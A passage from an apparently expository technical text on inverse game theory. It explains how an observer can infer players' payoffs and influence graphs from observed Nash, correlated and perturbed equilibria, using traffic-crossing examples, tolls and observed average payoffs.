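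In a polymatrix game, a player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others and adds up the payoffs. The outcomes are pairs of actions, one for the player and one for an opponent, and the probability of a pair is the probability of the opponent's action. Ten opponents with two actions each require only 40 parameters. The saving comes from assuming that the effects of different opponents add up. In the ring, this means $D_{yy} + D_{gg} = D_{yg} + D_{gy}$, which the payoffs in the table satisfy (2 − 4 = −1 − 1). If one car in the way were as bad as two, the polymatrix form would be wrong and the observer would be searching too small a set of payoffs.

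Congestion games need a less obvious shortcut. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and incurs a delay on each one that depends on how many players use it. An outcome is a resource together with a number of users, so 20 drivers and ten roads give 200 parameters per driver. The observer has to find the probability that exactly $L$ of the other players use a given road. If player $j$ uses it with probability $\pi_j$, and $f_j(L)$ is the probability that $L$ of the first $j$ players do, then

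$$f_j(L) = (1 - \pi_j)\, f_{j-1}(L) + \pi_j\, f_{j-1}(L-1),$$

starting from $f_0(0) = 1$. Either player $j$ stays off the road and $L$ of the earlier players use it, or player $j$ uses it and $L - 1$ of them do. For 19 other drivers this takes a few hundred small calculations instead of 524,288 combinations. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also use dynamic programming here, but the recursion printed in their paper is incorrect. For example, its formula for one user contains an extra factor equal to the probability of no users.

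Extra linear equations cover several related games. If a road has the same delay for everyone, the observer can set the players' corresponding parameters equal, although the players' programs must then be solved together. In a network design game, each of a link's $L$ users pays $1/L$ of its cost, so one unknown per link is enough. Ziani and colleagues note that all these compact constraints also fit into their method, including its calculation of how far apart two consistent games can be.

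### When the structure is unknown

The algorithm depends on knowing $O_i$. An observer often doesn't know who affects whom, and has to infer the graph as well as the payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider an observer who sees equilibria of several games and has a list of candidate structures for each game. The observer looks for a single set of payoff parameters that rationalizes all the equilibria under some choice of one structure per game. They prove that this problem is NP-hard for graphical games.

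The proof reduces 3-SAT to the inverse problem, so a fast method for the inverse problem would also give a fast method for 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding, for a list of clauses such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

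In the reduction, each variable becomes a player who can play True or False, and each clause becomes an observed game. In each game, an extra player with only one action is linked to one of the three players named in the clause, but the observer doesn't know which. Each named player takes the action that would satisfy its condition in the clause. A player's payoffs are the same in every game, except that they may depend on whether that player is linked to the extra player.

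Player $x$ has no link in the games whose clauses don't mention $x$. It plays True in one of these games and False in the others, so it must be indifferent when it has no link. The non-indifference condition from the previous section therefore requires it to prefer one action when it has the link. This means the observer cannot place the link at $x$ both in a game where $x$ plays True and in a game where $x$ plays False. Choosing a link in each game amounts to choosing a condition to satisfy in each clause, and consistent payoffs exist exactly when these choices don't contradict one another. Without the non-indifference condition, the problem would be trivial, since all-zero payoffs fit any structure.

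NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P = NP, but particular instances can still be easy. The difficulty in this proof comes from a structure that may differ from game to game while the payoffs stay the same. Three candidate structures for each of 20 games give $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. If one unknown structure underlies all the observations, the observer can run the linear program once for each candidate. For example, if each of 20 players responds to two unknown others, there are 171 possible pairs for each player, which makes 3,420 small programs in total.

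A fast search may still not find the right graph. When every driver in the ring yields independently with probability 2/3, the other drivers all behave alike, so any of the 171 pairs of them would explain a driver's play equally well, with the same eight payoffs.

### Learning who affects whom

The first method for learning both the graph and the payoffs of a large game from joint actions alone came from Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*. They restricted the payoffs much more than a general graphical game does. In their linear influence games, each player chooses $x_i = +1$ or $-1$, for example a vote for or against a bill, and receives

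$$u_i(x) = x_i \Big( \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij} x_j - b_i \Big).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the influence of player $j$ on player $i$, and $b_i$ is player $i$'s threshold. Each player therefore has one weight for every other player and one threshold.

They also assumed that the observations are noisy. With probability $q$, the observer sees one of the game's pure Nash equilibria, all equally likely, and otherwise one of the remaining joint actions, also equally likely. Any single equilibrium must be more likely than any single non-equilibrium. Under this model, the best-fitting game has few equilibria, and they account for many of the observations. If two equilibria account for 90 per cent of the observations in a 20-player game, the fitted model gives each a probability of about 0.45. Setting all weights and thresholds to zero makes every joint action an equilibrium, each with a probability of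 about one in a million. This trivial solution therefore has a low likelihood, although a linear program would accept it.

The graph remains ambiguous even when the observer knows every pure equilibrium. Honorio and Ortiz give three games, each with three players, in which the only pure equilibria are everyone playing +1 and everyone playing −1. In the first, player 2 follows player 1 and player 3 follows player 2. In the second, players 2 and 3 both follow player 1. In the third, every player influences every other. Because the games have the same pure equilibria, the noise model assigns any record the same probability under all three. Among games that fit equally well, Honorio and Ortiz prefer those with sparse graphs because they are easier to interpret, but this preference is not evidence that the omitted influences don't exist.

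Ghoshal and Honorio (2017), in *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, proved that a polynomial-time method can recover the full set of pure equilibria of a linear influence game. The method fits a logistic regression for each player, predicting its action from everyone else's, with a penalty that pushes most influence weights to zero. The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Each player has at most $k$ others who influence it.
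- Every equilibrium is more likely to appear in the data than any other joint action.
- Every joint action has some positive probability.
- In every equilibrium, each player strictly prefers its own action to the alternative.

With $n$ players, a number of observations proportional to $k^2 \log n$ is enough under favourable noise, and any method needs at least about $k \log n$. The third assumption implies that too little noise makes learning harder. If the observations only repeat a few equilibria, the players' actions are so closely correlated that the regression cannot separate one player's influence from another's.

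These assumptions still don't identify the graph. Suppose three players form a circle in which player 1 follows player 2, player 2 follows player 3 and player 3 follows player 1. The only pure equilibria are again the two unanimous ones, and every player strictly prefers its own action in both. The same is true when all three influence each other, so we couldn't distinguish the circle from the complete graph even if we knew the equilibria perfectly.

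Ghoshal and Honorio (2017), in *Learning Sparse Polymatrix Games in Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity*, extended the approach to polymatrix games with any finite number of actions, again assuming that each player has few neighbours. They no longer needed every joint action to have positive probability, but their result was weaker. Because the logistic model doesn't match the process that generates the data, even unlimited observations may not reveal the true payoffs. In general, the equilibria of the learned game are only approximate equilibria of the true one, and exact recovery requires a large enough gap between the payoffs of equilibrium actions and those of the alternatives. The paper also describes a result by Garg and Jaakkola, who found that learning a polymatrix game by separating observed from unobserved actions with the widest margin is NP-hard, even when the graph is a tree.

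Ghoshal and Honorio applied their method to votes in the US Supreme Court, Congress and the UN General Assembly. It grouped justices into liberal and conservative blocs, separated Democrats from Republicans, and placed Arab League countries together. These groupings are plausible, but they are weak evidence of influence. The model treats every vote as another play of the same game, so two senators who react alike to the content of each bill may appear to influence each other even if they don't. Honorio and Ortiz cautioned that validating individual influences in their own Senate graph would take controlled experiments.

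*Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games* (2022) trains a model to infer the network of a game from the players' equilibrium actions. The method does not require knowing the form of the payoff function, but it assumes that the games used for training resemble the one under study.

Another option is to intervene. *Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing* (2026) considers players who each choose a number $x_i$, with equilibrium actions

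$$x_i^* = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \ne i} g_{ij}\, x_j^*.$$

For 20 players, an observed equilibrium gives 20 equations in 400 unknowns (380 influences $g_{ij}$ and 20 individual terms $\alpha_i$). Once play has settled, further observations only repeat the same equations. The paper proposes disturbing the players with a probing signal and observing how their responses spread. In its example, an aggregator uses households' adjustments to infer how they affect one another.

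## How many payoff functions fit one observed equilibrium

Infinitely many payoff functions rationalize any observed equilibrium, even in a two-player game whose structure the observer knows. But the set of these functions is much smaller for some equilibria than for others. A single equation rules out almost every payoff function, while an inequality may rule out only half of them. We can measure the set by counting the equations and inequalities that an observation provides, after setting aside the differences between payoff functions that we can never infer from equilibrium play.

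### Strategically equivalent payoffs

Suppose we multiply player $i$'s payoffs by a positive number $\alpha_i$ and add a term $c_i(a_{-i})$ that depends only on the other players' actions:

$$u_i'(a) = \alpha_i\,u_i(a) + c_i(a_{-i}), \qquad \alpha_i > 0.$$

The old and new payoffs are strategically equivalent, and they have the same equilibria. To prove this, take any deviation $f$. Player $i$'s regret under the new payoffs is

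$$r_f'(a) = \alpha_i\,u_i(f(a_i), a_{-i}) + c_i(a_{-i}) - \alpha_i\,u_i(a) - c_i(a_{-i}) = \alpha_i\,r_f(a).$$

The added term cancels because the others' actions stay the same when player $i$ deviates. Expected regret is therefore multiplied by $\alpha_i$, so it is zero or less under the new payoffs exactly when it was under the old ones. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium require only that expected regret be zero or less. Nash equilibrium also requires the players to choose independently, which doesn't depend on payoffs. The old and new payoffs therefore have the same equilibria of all three kinds.

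The proof covers only exact equilibrium. If the observer allows regret up to some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the scale of the payoffs matters, because multiplying all payoffs by ten turns a regret of 0.1 into a regret of 1.

Tewolde (2021) proved a converse in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*. He considered all transformations that replace each payoff by a function of that payoff alone, where the function may differ between players and joint actions. Only those in the formula above preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. A particular game can still share its equilibria with games that are not strategically equivalent to it. If each driver at the crossing gains 1 by going rather than yielding, whatever the other does, the only equilibrium is for both to go. The same is true if each gains 1 when the other yields and 5 when the other goes, but no rescaling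 turns one game into the other. So even an observer who knew every equilibrium of a game could not always recover its payoffs up to strategic equivalence.

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that the added terms can change the players' equilibrium payoffs and their maximin strategies, the strategies with the best worst case. In the original crossing game, driver 1 can guarantee itself 2 by yielding but only 0 by going. If we subtract 10 from its payoff whenever driver 2 yields, the worst case becomes −4 for yielding and −3 for going. A driver who cared only about the worst case would now go, although the equilibria are the same.

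It is easier to count payoff functions if we choose one representative from each group that differs only in these terms. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) uses the one in which a player's payoffs average zero over its own actions, for each combination of the others' actions. Driver 1's payoffs when driver 2 yields, 6 and 7, become −0.5 and 0.5. Its payoffs when driver 2 goes, 2 and 0, become 1 and −1. The gains $g = 1$ and $h = 2$ are unchanged.

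In a two-player game with $m$ actions each, player 1 has $m^2$ payoffs. For each of player 2's $m$ actions, adding a constant to all of player 1's payoffs against that action leaves the equilibria unchanged. With ten actions each, only 90 of the 100 payoff dimensions can therefore affect equilibrium. The scale of the payoffs is still free within those 90 dimensions.

### One joint action, repeated

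Suppose two players each have $m$ actions and always play the same joint action. If this joint action is a Nash equilibrium, player 1's payoff from it must be at least as high as the payoff player 1 would get by switching to any of the $m-1$ other actions while player 2's action stays the same.

The fraction of payoff tables that pass this test depends on how we weight them. If the entries are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each of the $m$ entries in the column is equally likely to be the largest, so the observation fits $1/m$ of player 1's tables. The same holds for player 2, so the observation fits $1/m^2$ of all games. With ten actions each, it fits 1/10 of each player's tables and 1/100 of all games.

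The choice of continuous distribution makes no difference, because a pure equilibrium depends only on the order of the payoffs, as *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) points out. But ties matter. If each player has two actions and every payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the alternative action is strictly better only a quarter of the time, so the observation fits 9/16 of the games, compared with 1/4 without ties.

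The observed equilibrium rules out 99 per cent of ten-action games, but the observer learns only which entry is the largest in one column of each player's table. The other 90 of player 1's 100 payoffs could be anything. The observation supplies no equations, so the set of player 1's payoffs consistent with it still has all 100 dimensions.

The contrast is sharper with more players. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) shows that when payoffs are independent draws, the probability that a given joint action is an equilibrium is a product with one factor per player. For 20 players with two actions each and no ties, it is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Yet observing an equilibrium rules out only half of each player's possible payoff functions, because each player has 524,288 possible gains from switching, one for each combination of the others' actions,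 and the observation fixes the sign of only one.

A ten-action game has 100 joint actions, each an equilibrium with probability 1/100, so the average number of pure equilibria is exactly one. But some games have several and so fit more than one possible observation, and others have none. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) shows that as the number of players grows, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, under which about 37 per cent of games have none. The same limit holds for two players as their number of actions grows. Observing any pure equilibrium therefore rules out a substantial share of games.

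### Mixed Nash equilibrium

If player 1 uses all $m$ of its actions in a Nash equilibrium, its expected payoff $w(x)$ must be the same for every action $x$. This gives $m-1$ independent equations in $m^2$ payoffs. With ten actions, nine equations leave 91 of the 100 dimensions free. Ten of those correspond to adding a constant to a column, which raises every $w(x)$ by the same amount and so doesn't change player 1's incentives. Removing them leaves 81, or $(m-1)^2$ in general. The equilibrium therefore eliminates nine of the 90 dimensions that affect incentives. If player 1 uses only $k$ of its actions, there are $k-1$ equations, plus an inequality for each unused action.

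Under any continuous distribution over payoffs, a set with fewer dimensions than the whole space has probability zero. The observer therefore seems to have ruled out almost every game, although the remaining set has 81 dimensions. This is because the observer knows the frequencies exactly, not because mixed equilibria are rare. If payoffs are independent continuous draws, a quarter of games with two players and two actions have an equilibrium in which both players mix. But each of these games has its own pair of frequencies, and the observer keeps only the games that match the observed pair.

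By the same reasoning, a very small change in behaviour can greatly change the consistent set. Suppose driver 2 always yields. If driver 1 always goes, the observer concludes that $g \ge 0$. If driver 1 instead yields once in a thousand crossings in an exact equilibrium, it must be indifferent between going and yielding, so $g = 0$. Barbara and colleagues give a similar example, in which a payoff matrix fits a player who always uses one action but stays a fixed distance from every matrix that fits a player who sometimes uses the other, however rarely.

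### Correlated equilibrium

The equations for a mixed Nash equilibrium arise because a player's own action gives it no information about what the others are doing. In a correlated equilibrium, it can. Let $q_x(z)$ be the probability that player 2 plays $z$ when player 1 is told to play $x$. If $q_x$ and $q_y$ are the same, player 1 faces the same decision whether it is told to play $x$ or $y$. Equilibrium requires $x$ to be at least as good as $y$ in the first case and $y$ to be at least as good as $x$ in the second, so the two must be equally good.

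Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026), in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*, state this condition for equality and show that no other condition forces equality. Given any correlated equilibrium of a game, they can change the payoffs slightly so that the distribution remains an equilibrium and a player told to play $x$ strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever $q_x$ and $q_y$ differ.

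We can also write down such payoffs directly. For every action $x$ that player 1 uses, let

$$u(x,z) = 2q_x(z) - \sum_{z'} q_x(z')^2.$$

When player 1's part is $x$, following it is better than switching to another used action $y$ by

$$\sum_z \big(q_x(z) - q_y(z)\big)^2,$$

which is positive unless the two conditional distributions are identical. Actions that player 1 never uses can have a payoff of −2 everywhere, which makes them worse than any action in use.

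The number of equations for a player is therefore the number of actions the player uses minus the number of different conditional distributions the player faces. In a fully mixed Nash equilibrium there is only one such distribution, which gives $m-1$ again. If every action comes with a different distribution, there are no equations. All the inequalities can then be strict, and small changes to the payoffs leave them true, so the consistent set has the full $m^2$ dimensions. It is a cone, because multiplying any member by a positive number gives another member. For ten actions, it has 100 dimensions, or 90 without the column terms.

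In the correlated equilibrium at the crossing, with probability 1/3 on each joint action other than (go, go), a driver's two signals give different distributions over the other driver's action, so no equations constrain the payoffs. The formula gives driver 1 a payoff of 1/2 from yielding whatever the other driver does, 1 from going when the other yields, and −1 from a collision. Then $g = 1/2$ and $h = 3/2$, which strictly satisfy both inequalities in $0 \le g \le h$.

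The earlier three-action example comparing the correlated and coarse programs falls in between. The row player's three actions came with two different distributions, which is why the correlated program has one equation. The coarse program has none, so its consistent set has six dimensions instead of five.

### Three observations of the crossing

Driver 1's payoffs affect equilibrium only through $g$ and $h$, so we can plot them as a point $(g, h)$ in a plane. The true payoffs are at (1, 2), and strategically equivalent payoffs lie on the ray from the origin through that point. We can therefore measure the size of a consistent set by the share of directions it covers.

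If the four payoffs are independent draws from one normal distribution, $g$ and $h$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. The wedge $0 \le g \le h$ spans the 45 degrees between the $h$ axis and the diagonal, which is 1/8 of all directions. Driver 2's gains satisfy the same inequalities because the observed distribution is symmetric between the drivers. The observation therefore fits 1/64 of the games.

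| Observed play | Consistent set for driver 1 | Dimensions | Share for driver 1 | Share for both drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (go, yield) | Half-plane, $g \ge 0$ | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Mixed Nash | Line, $h = 2g$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlated, 1/3 each | Wedge, $0 \le g \le h$ | 2 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The mixed equilibrium is the most informative of the three, whether judged by dimension or by share of directions, because it fixes the ratio of $h$ to $g$. A driver is indifferent when the other yields with probability $h/(g+h)$, so the observer can infer one driver's ratio from how often the other yields. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) uses a crossing where a driver gets 1 for going alone, −99 for a collision and 0 for stopping. Here $h$ is 99 times $g$, so each driver stops 99 times in 100 in the mixed equilibrium.

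But the observer can't tell from the mixed equilibrium what kind of game the drivers are playing, because the point $g = -1$, $h = -2$ is also on the line $h = 2g$, and a driver with these values wants to match the other's action. We can obtain these values by swapping driver 1's payoffs from yielding with its payoffs from going. The driver then gets 7 when both yield, 6 when it goes alone, 0 when it yields and the other goes, and 2 when both go.

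Each driver could be of either type, which gives three kinds of game:

- If both want to do the opposite of the other, this is the original game, with pure equilibria (go, yield) and (yield, go).
- If both want to match, the pure equilibria are (yield, yield) and (go, go).
- If one wants to match and the other wants to differ, there is no pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is the only one, even among correlated equilibria.

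In all of these games, it is an equilibrium for each driver to yield with probability 2/3, so recording their actions for longer would not help to tell the games apart.

The correlated equilibrium leaves a larger set of payoff functions by both measures, but it excludes those in which drivers want to match each other's actions. The observer still doesn't know whether avoiding a collision matters slightly more than going first or a hundred times more.

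### Dimension, probability and width

The dimension of a consistent set depends only on the equations, but its probability also depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Suppose the observer expects driver 1's payoffs to vary ten times as much when driver 2 goes as when driver 2 yields, since a collision could be minor or disastrous. If the payoffs are still independent and normal, the wedge has a probability of about 23 per cent instead of 12.5, even though the observation and the inequalities are the same.

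Assumptions about how the players' payoffs are related matter even more. In a two-player game with ten actions each, a given joint action is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/100 if the players' payoffs are independent. If the players always receive identical payoffs, its payoff only needs to be the largest of the 19 in its row and column, so the probability is 1/19. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, player 1's payoff must be the largest in its column and the smallest in its row, so the probability is 1/923,780. These figures assume that the separate entries are independent continuous draws.

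A third measure is width, or how much two members of the consistent set can differ. Ziani and colleagues use the set's diameter, because a large diameter means the observer cannot draw sharp conclusions about the payoffs. The observer has to remove the harmless terms first. Otherwise, if payoffs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the constant functions 1 and −1 both fit every observation and differ by 2 everywhere, the greatest difference possible.

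If we make driver 1's payoffs average zero in each column and keep them between −1 and 1, they take the form

$$u(\text{yield},\text{yield}) = -\tfrac{g}{2}, \quad u(\text{go},\text{yield}) = \tfrac{g}{2}, \quad u(\text{yield},\text{go}) = \tfrac{h}{2}, \quad u(\text{go},\text{go}) = -\tfrac{h}{2}.$$

On the line $h = 2g$, the payoff from a collision can range from −1 to 1, so the line has a width of 2. In the wedge, that payoff can only range from −1 to 0 and no other payoff varies by more than 1, so the wedge has a width of 1. The line is wider even though it has fewer dimensions and probability zero. The half-plane $g \ge 0$ also has a width of 2, because it leaves $h$ unrestricted.

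Allowing for some regret doesn't shorten the line. If the observer accepts an expected regret of up to $\varepsilon$ for each switch, the mixed equilibrium gives the strip

$$-4.5\,\varepsilon \;\le\; h - 2g \;\le\; 9\,\varepsilon.$$

The strip has a positive probability, but it still contains both the driver who wants to match and the driver who wants to differ. Without limits on the payoffs, it would extend infinitely in both directions. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) describes a similar problem for noisy players, who choose better actions more often than worse ones. If their observed strategies don't give enough independent equations, the set of parameters that fit is infinite and unbounded.

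Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a precise answer either. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) studies games in which today's actions affect tomorrow's situation, and the observer sees a player respond to several strategies of a rival. If the rival acts with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three situations, the equations may be independent, but they are so similar that small errors in the observed frequencies produce large errors in the estimated payoffs.

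Data on US airlines provide an example. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of quarters on the routes studied, so the data rarely showed how its competitors responded to its absence. Some payoff differences that depended on Southwest's actions were identifiable in principle, but even for the easiest one to estimate, the range of values compatible with the data was 52.7 units wide. The range for the observed behaviour was 8.9 on the same scale.

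## How further observations narrow the set

A second observation narrows the consistent set only if it differs from the first. An observer who knows that the drivers at one crossing always play (go, yield) can conclude that $g \ge 0$ for driver 1, and seeing the same equilibrium again gives the same inequality. Suppose drivers with the same payoffs have settled on the mixed equilibrium at a second crossing. This adds the equation $h = 2g$. Together, the two observations leave only the ray from the origin through the true payoffs, $g = 1$ and $h = 2$. The same is true for driver 2.

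Observing more equilibria of this game cannot shorten the ray, because strategically equivalent payoffs have the same equilibria. The origin, where $g = h = 0$, also remains, so constant payoffs still fit. The observer may never see a second equilibrium, because many games have only one and two crossings are rarely exactly alike.

### Games that are nearly the same

*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* allows for small differences between the games. Each observation $k$ comes from a perturbed version of one underlying game, played at a different place or time. The observer sees the whole distribution $p^k$ over joint actions in each version and assumes it is a correlated equilibrium of that version. Each version may have several such equilibria, and the observer assumes nothing about how the players choose between them.

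The observer doesn't know the perturbations either, only that they lie in some bounded set. Ziani and colleagues give the example of an analyst who watches the same roads every day. Accidents and road works change the delays. The analyst would find it hard to say how likely each change is, but could more easily say that no payoff moves by more than some amount $\delta$.

Let $u$ be player 1's payoff function in the underlying game and $u^k$ its payoff function in version $k$. The observer looks for numbers that satisfy

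$$\sum_z p^k(x,z)\,[u^k(x,z) - u^k(y,z)] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and all } x \ne y,$$

$$-\delta \;\le\; u^k(x,z) - u(x,z) \;\le\; \delta \quad \text{for all } k, x, z.$$

The consistent set contains every $u$ for which suitable $u^k$ exist. All the constraints are linear, so the set is convex, as it was with a single observation. With ten actions per player and 50 observations, player 1's program has 5,100 unknowns and 14,500 inequalities, which is small for a linear program.

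An observer who expects most perturbations to be small but a few to be large can limit the sum of their squares instead. That constraint is quadratic, but the set is still convex and the problem easy to solve. Ziani and colleagues also show that the observer can add any linear condition on the payoffs, and so test whether a zero-sum game or an exact potential game would fit.

When $\delta$ limits each perturbation separately, the consistent set is the intersection of the sets obtained from each observation alone. At the crossing, $g$ is the difference between two payoffs, each of which can be off by $\delta$, so (go, yield) now implies only that $g \ge -2\delta$. The mixed equilibrium gives $-6\delta \le h - 2g \le 6\delta$. Observing the same distribution again doesn't narrow the set, because it adds the same constraints.

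Constant payoffs are consistent with any number of such observations, because setting $u$ and all the $u^k$ to the same constant requires no perturbation. An observer who searches for the game that requires the smallest perturbations may therefore get constant payoffs and a perfect fit.

### The diameter

Ziani and colleagues measure the width of the consistent set by its diameter, the largest difference in any single payoff between two games in the set. The observer's choice among consistent games matters little when the diameter is small, but no method can recover the payoffs accurately from these observations when it is large.

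To compute it, the observer takes one payoff, such as player 1's payoff when both drivers go, and finds two consistent games in which that payoff differs as much as possible. This is a linear program with two copies of the underlying game and of all its perturbed versions. The observer repeats this for every payoff of both players and takes the largest answer. If the players have $m_1$ and $m_2$ actions, there are $2m_1m_2$ programs, so eight at the crossing and 200 in a game with ten actions each. A single linear program is not enough, because the largest of several differences is not a linear objective. Each difference needs to be maximized in only one direction, because swapping the two games reverses its sign.

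Constant payoffs make the diameter infinite unless the observer learns more about the payoffs or normalizes them.

### Known changes in payoffs

A payoff shifter is a known change in payoffs, such as a toll, under which the observer sees the game played again. The program subtracts this known change from $u^k - u$ and applies the constraint on the perturbations to the remainder.

Suppose both drivers pay a toll $t$ for going. Driver 1's gain from going when the other yields falls from $g$ to $g - t$, and its gain from yielding when the other goes rises from $h$ to $h + t$. At a toll of 0.5 the observer sees (go, yield), so $g - 0.5 \ge 0$. At a toll of 1.5 the observer sees (yield, yield), so $g - 1.5 \le 0$. Together these give

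$$0.5 \le g \le 1.5,$$

which includes the true value of 1. Unlike play without a toll, this fixes the scale, because the toll measures driver 1's gain in the units in which the driver pays. It also rules out constant payoffs for driver 1, since a driver who didn't care what happened would not pay 0.5 to go.

These two observations reveal much less about driver 2, who yields both times. They show only that its $g$ is at most 1.5 and its $h$ is at least −0.5, so constant payoffs still fit. Driver 1's $h$ also remains unknown, because driver 2 never goes. To learn about it, the observer needs to see what driver 1 does when driver 2 goes, for example under a subsidy (a negative toll) for going.

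| Toll on going | Observed play | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (go, yield) | $g \ge 0.5$ | $h \ge -0.5$ |
| 1.5 | (yield, yield) | $g \le 1.5$ | $g \le 1.5$ |
| −1 | (yield, go) | $h \ge 1$ | $g \ge -1$ |
| −3 | (go, go) | $h \le 3$ | $h \le 3$ |

The last row requires a subsidy large enough to make both drivers go, so this method of learning how much they dislike collisions causes collisions.

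Even with all four observations, the diameter is infinite, because no toll can reveal a bonus that driver 1 receives whenever driver 2 yields. If we remove such bonuses by setting the payoff from yielding to zero, the diameter is 3.5, the range of driver 2's $h$. If the observer also knows that the two drivers have the same payoffs, the diameter falls to 2.

Payoff shifters also make the assumption of equilibrium testable. Suppose the observer had seen (go, yield) at a toll of 1.5 and (yield, yield) at a toll of 0.5. Driver 1's choices would then require both $g \ge 1.5$ and $g \le 0.5$. Only unseen perturbations of at least $\delta = 0.25$ could reconcile these conditions. An observer who was sure that the perturbations were smaller would have to reject the model. Without the toll, no observed play could force that rejection.

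Mixed play gives sharper conclusions because a driver who mixes must be indifferent between the two actions, which provides an equation. Without a toll, each driver in the mixed equilibrium yields with probability 2/3, so $h = 2g$. With a toll of 0.5, this probability rises to 5/6, so $5(g - 0.5) = h + 0.5$. Together, these equations give $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, so two mixed equilibria recover the incentives exactly if there are no unseen perturbations. If each payoff can be off by $\delta$, they determine $g$ to within $6\delta$.

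The possible error in $g$ depends heavily on the size of the toll. A toll of 0.01 would raise the probability of yielding only from 0.667 to 0.670. The two equations would still have a single solution, but they would be so similar that $g$ could be off by as much as $398\delta$.

Liu and Lin prove a general limit of this kind for games in which today's actions affect tomorrow's situation. Suppose there are $M$ possible situations and $K$ independent ways in which the rivals' actions can enter a player's payoff. The observer must then see the player respond to at least $(MK-1)/(M-1)$ different rival strategies, rounded up, and changes in how actions affect the future cannot replace them. If all those strategies lie within a distance $\eta$ of a common baseline, the weakest signal about payoffs is at most proportional to $\eta^d$, however many strategies the observer sees. Here $d$ is the largest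 number of rivals whose actions interact in the payoff.

### Observed average payoffs

Sometimes the observer also learns how well the players did. Ziani and colleagues mention an analyst who sees two firms' quarterly revenues, and one who sees how long drivers spend in traffic. If player 1's average payoff in version $k$ is $v^k$, the observer can add the equation

$$\sum_{x,z} p^k(x,z)\,u^k(x,z) = v^k.$$

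Suppose four crossings have drivers with identical payoffs but different habits. The drivers always play (go, yield) at the first and (yield, go) at the second. At the third they follow the correlated equilibrium with probability 1/3 on each joint action other than (go, go), and at the fourth they play the mixed equilibrium. We can stack the four distributions as the rows of a matrix $E$, with columns for (yield, yield), (yield, go), (go, yield) and (go, go):

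$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 4/9 & 2/9 & 2/9 & 1/9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Driver 1's average payoffs at the four crossings are 7, 2, 5 and 14/3. The first two are the driver's payoffs from (go, yield) and (yield, go). The third gives $3 \times 5 - 7 - 2 = 6$ as the payoff when both yield, and the fourth then gives $42 - 24 - 4 - 14 = 0$ as the payoff from a collision. The observer has now recovered the whole payoff table, including the bonuses that tolls could not reveal.

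With unseen perturbations, the observer can recover the payoffs only approximately. Ziani and colleagues bound the error when there are as many observations as joint actions and the rows of $E$ are linearly independent. Let $u$ be the true payoff function and $\hat u$ any other consistent one, both written as vectors. Each row of $E$ is a probability distribution, and no payoff in version $k$ differs from $u$ by more than $\delta$, so the average of $u$ over $p^k$ is within $\delta$ of $v^k$. The same is true of $\hat u$. The two averages therefore differ by at most $2\delta$ in every observation:

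$$\|E(u - \hat u)\|_\infty \le 2\delta.$$

The maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value. Multiplying by $E^{-1}$ gives

$$\|u - \hat u\|_\infty \;\le\; 2\,\|E^{-1}\|_\infty\,\delta,$$

where $\|E^{-1}\|_\infty$ is found by adding up the absolute values in each row of $E^{-1}$ and taking the largest total.

In the example with four crossings, this total is 25, so the bound is $50\delta$. The largest total comes from the row for the collision payoff, which is hard to learn because collisions happen at only one crossing, and only one time in nine there. The other rows give smaller bounds: $10\delta$ for the payoff when both drivers yield and $2\delta$ for the payoffs when one driver goes alone.

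Average payoffs from enough different distributions would reveal the payoffs even if the players were not in equilibrium, because the derivation doesn't use the equilibrium inequalities. Those inequalities can only shrink the set further. But equilibrium makes it harder to find enough different distributions. When two players have ten actions each, the observer needs 100 linearly independent distributions, all of them equilibria of games close to the underlying one. If each player has an action that is much better than the rest whatever the other player does, small perturbations never change what the players do, and the observer learns only one payoff per player. For games in which some joint actions never occur, Ziani and colleagues suggest recovering the payoffs of those that do and assuming that all the others have lower payoffs.

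Distributions that are independent but similar give a weak bound. Suppose there are four joint actions, and each of four equilibria puts probability 0.26 on a different one and divides the rest equally. Then $\|E^{-1}\|_\infty$ is 112, so the bound is $224\delta$. Very different payoffs can in fact fit the same observations, as a simplified version of an example by Ziani and colleagues shows. Player 1's average payoff is $\delta$ in the two equilibria that favour column 1 and $-\delta$ in the two that favour column 2. These averages are consistent with underlying payoffs that are all zero, if each observed game adds or subtracts $\delta$ everywhere. They are also consistent with player 1 always getting $75\delta$ in column 1 and $-75\delta$ in column 2, with no perturbations.

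### Recovering payoffs in simulations

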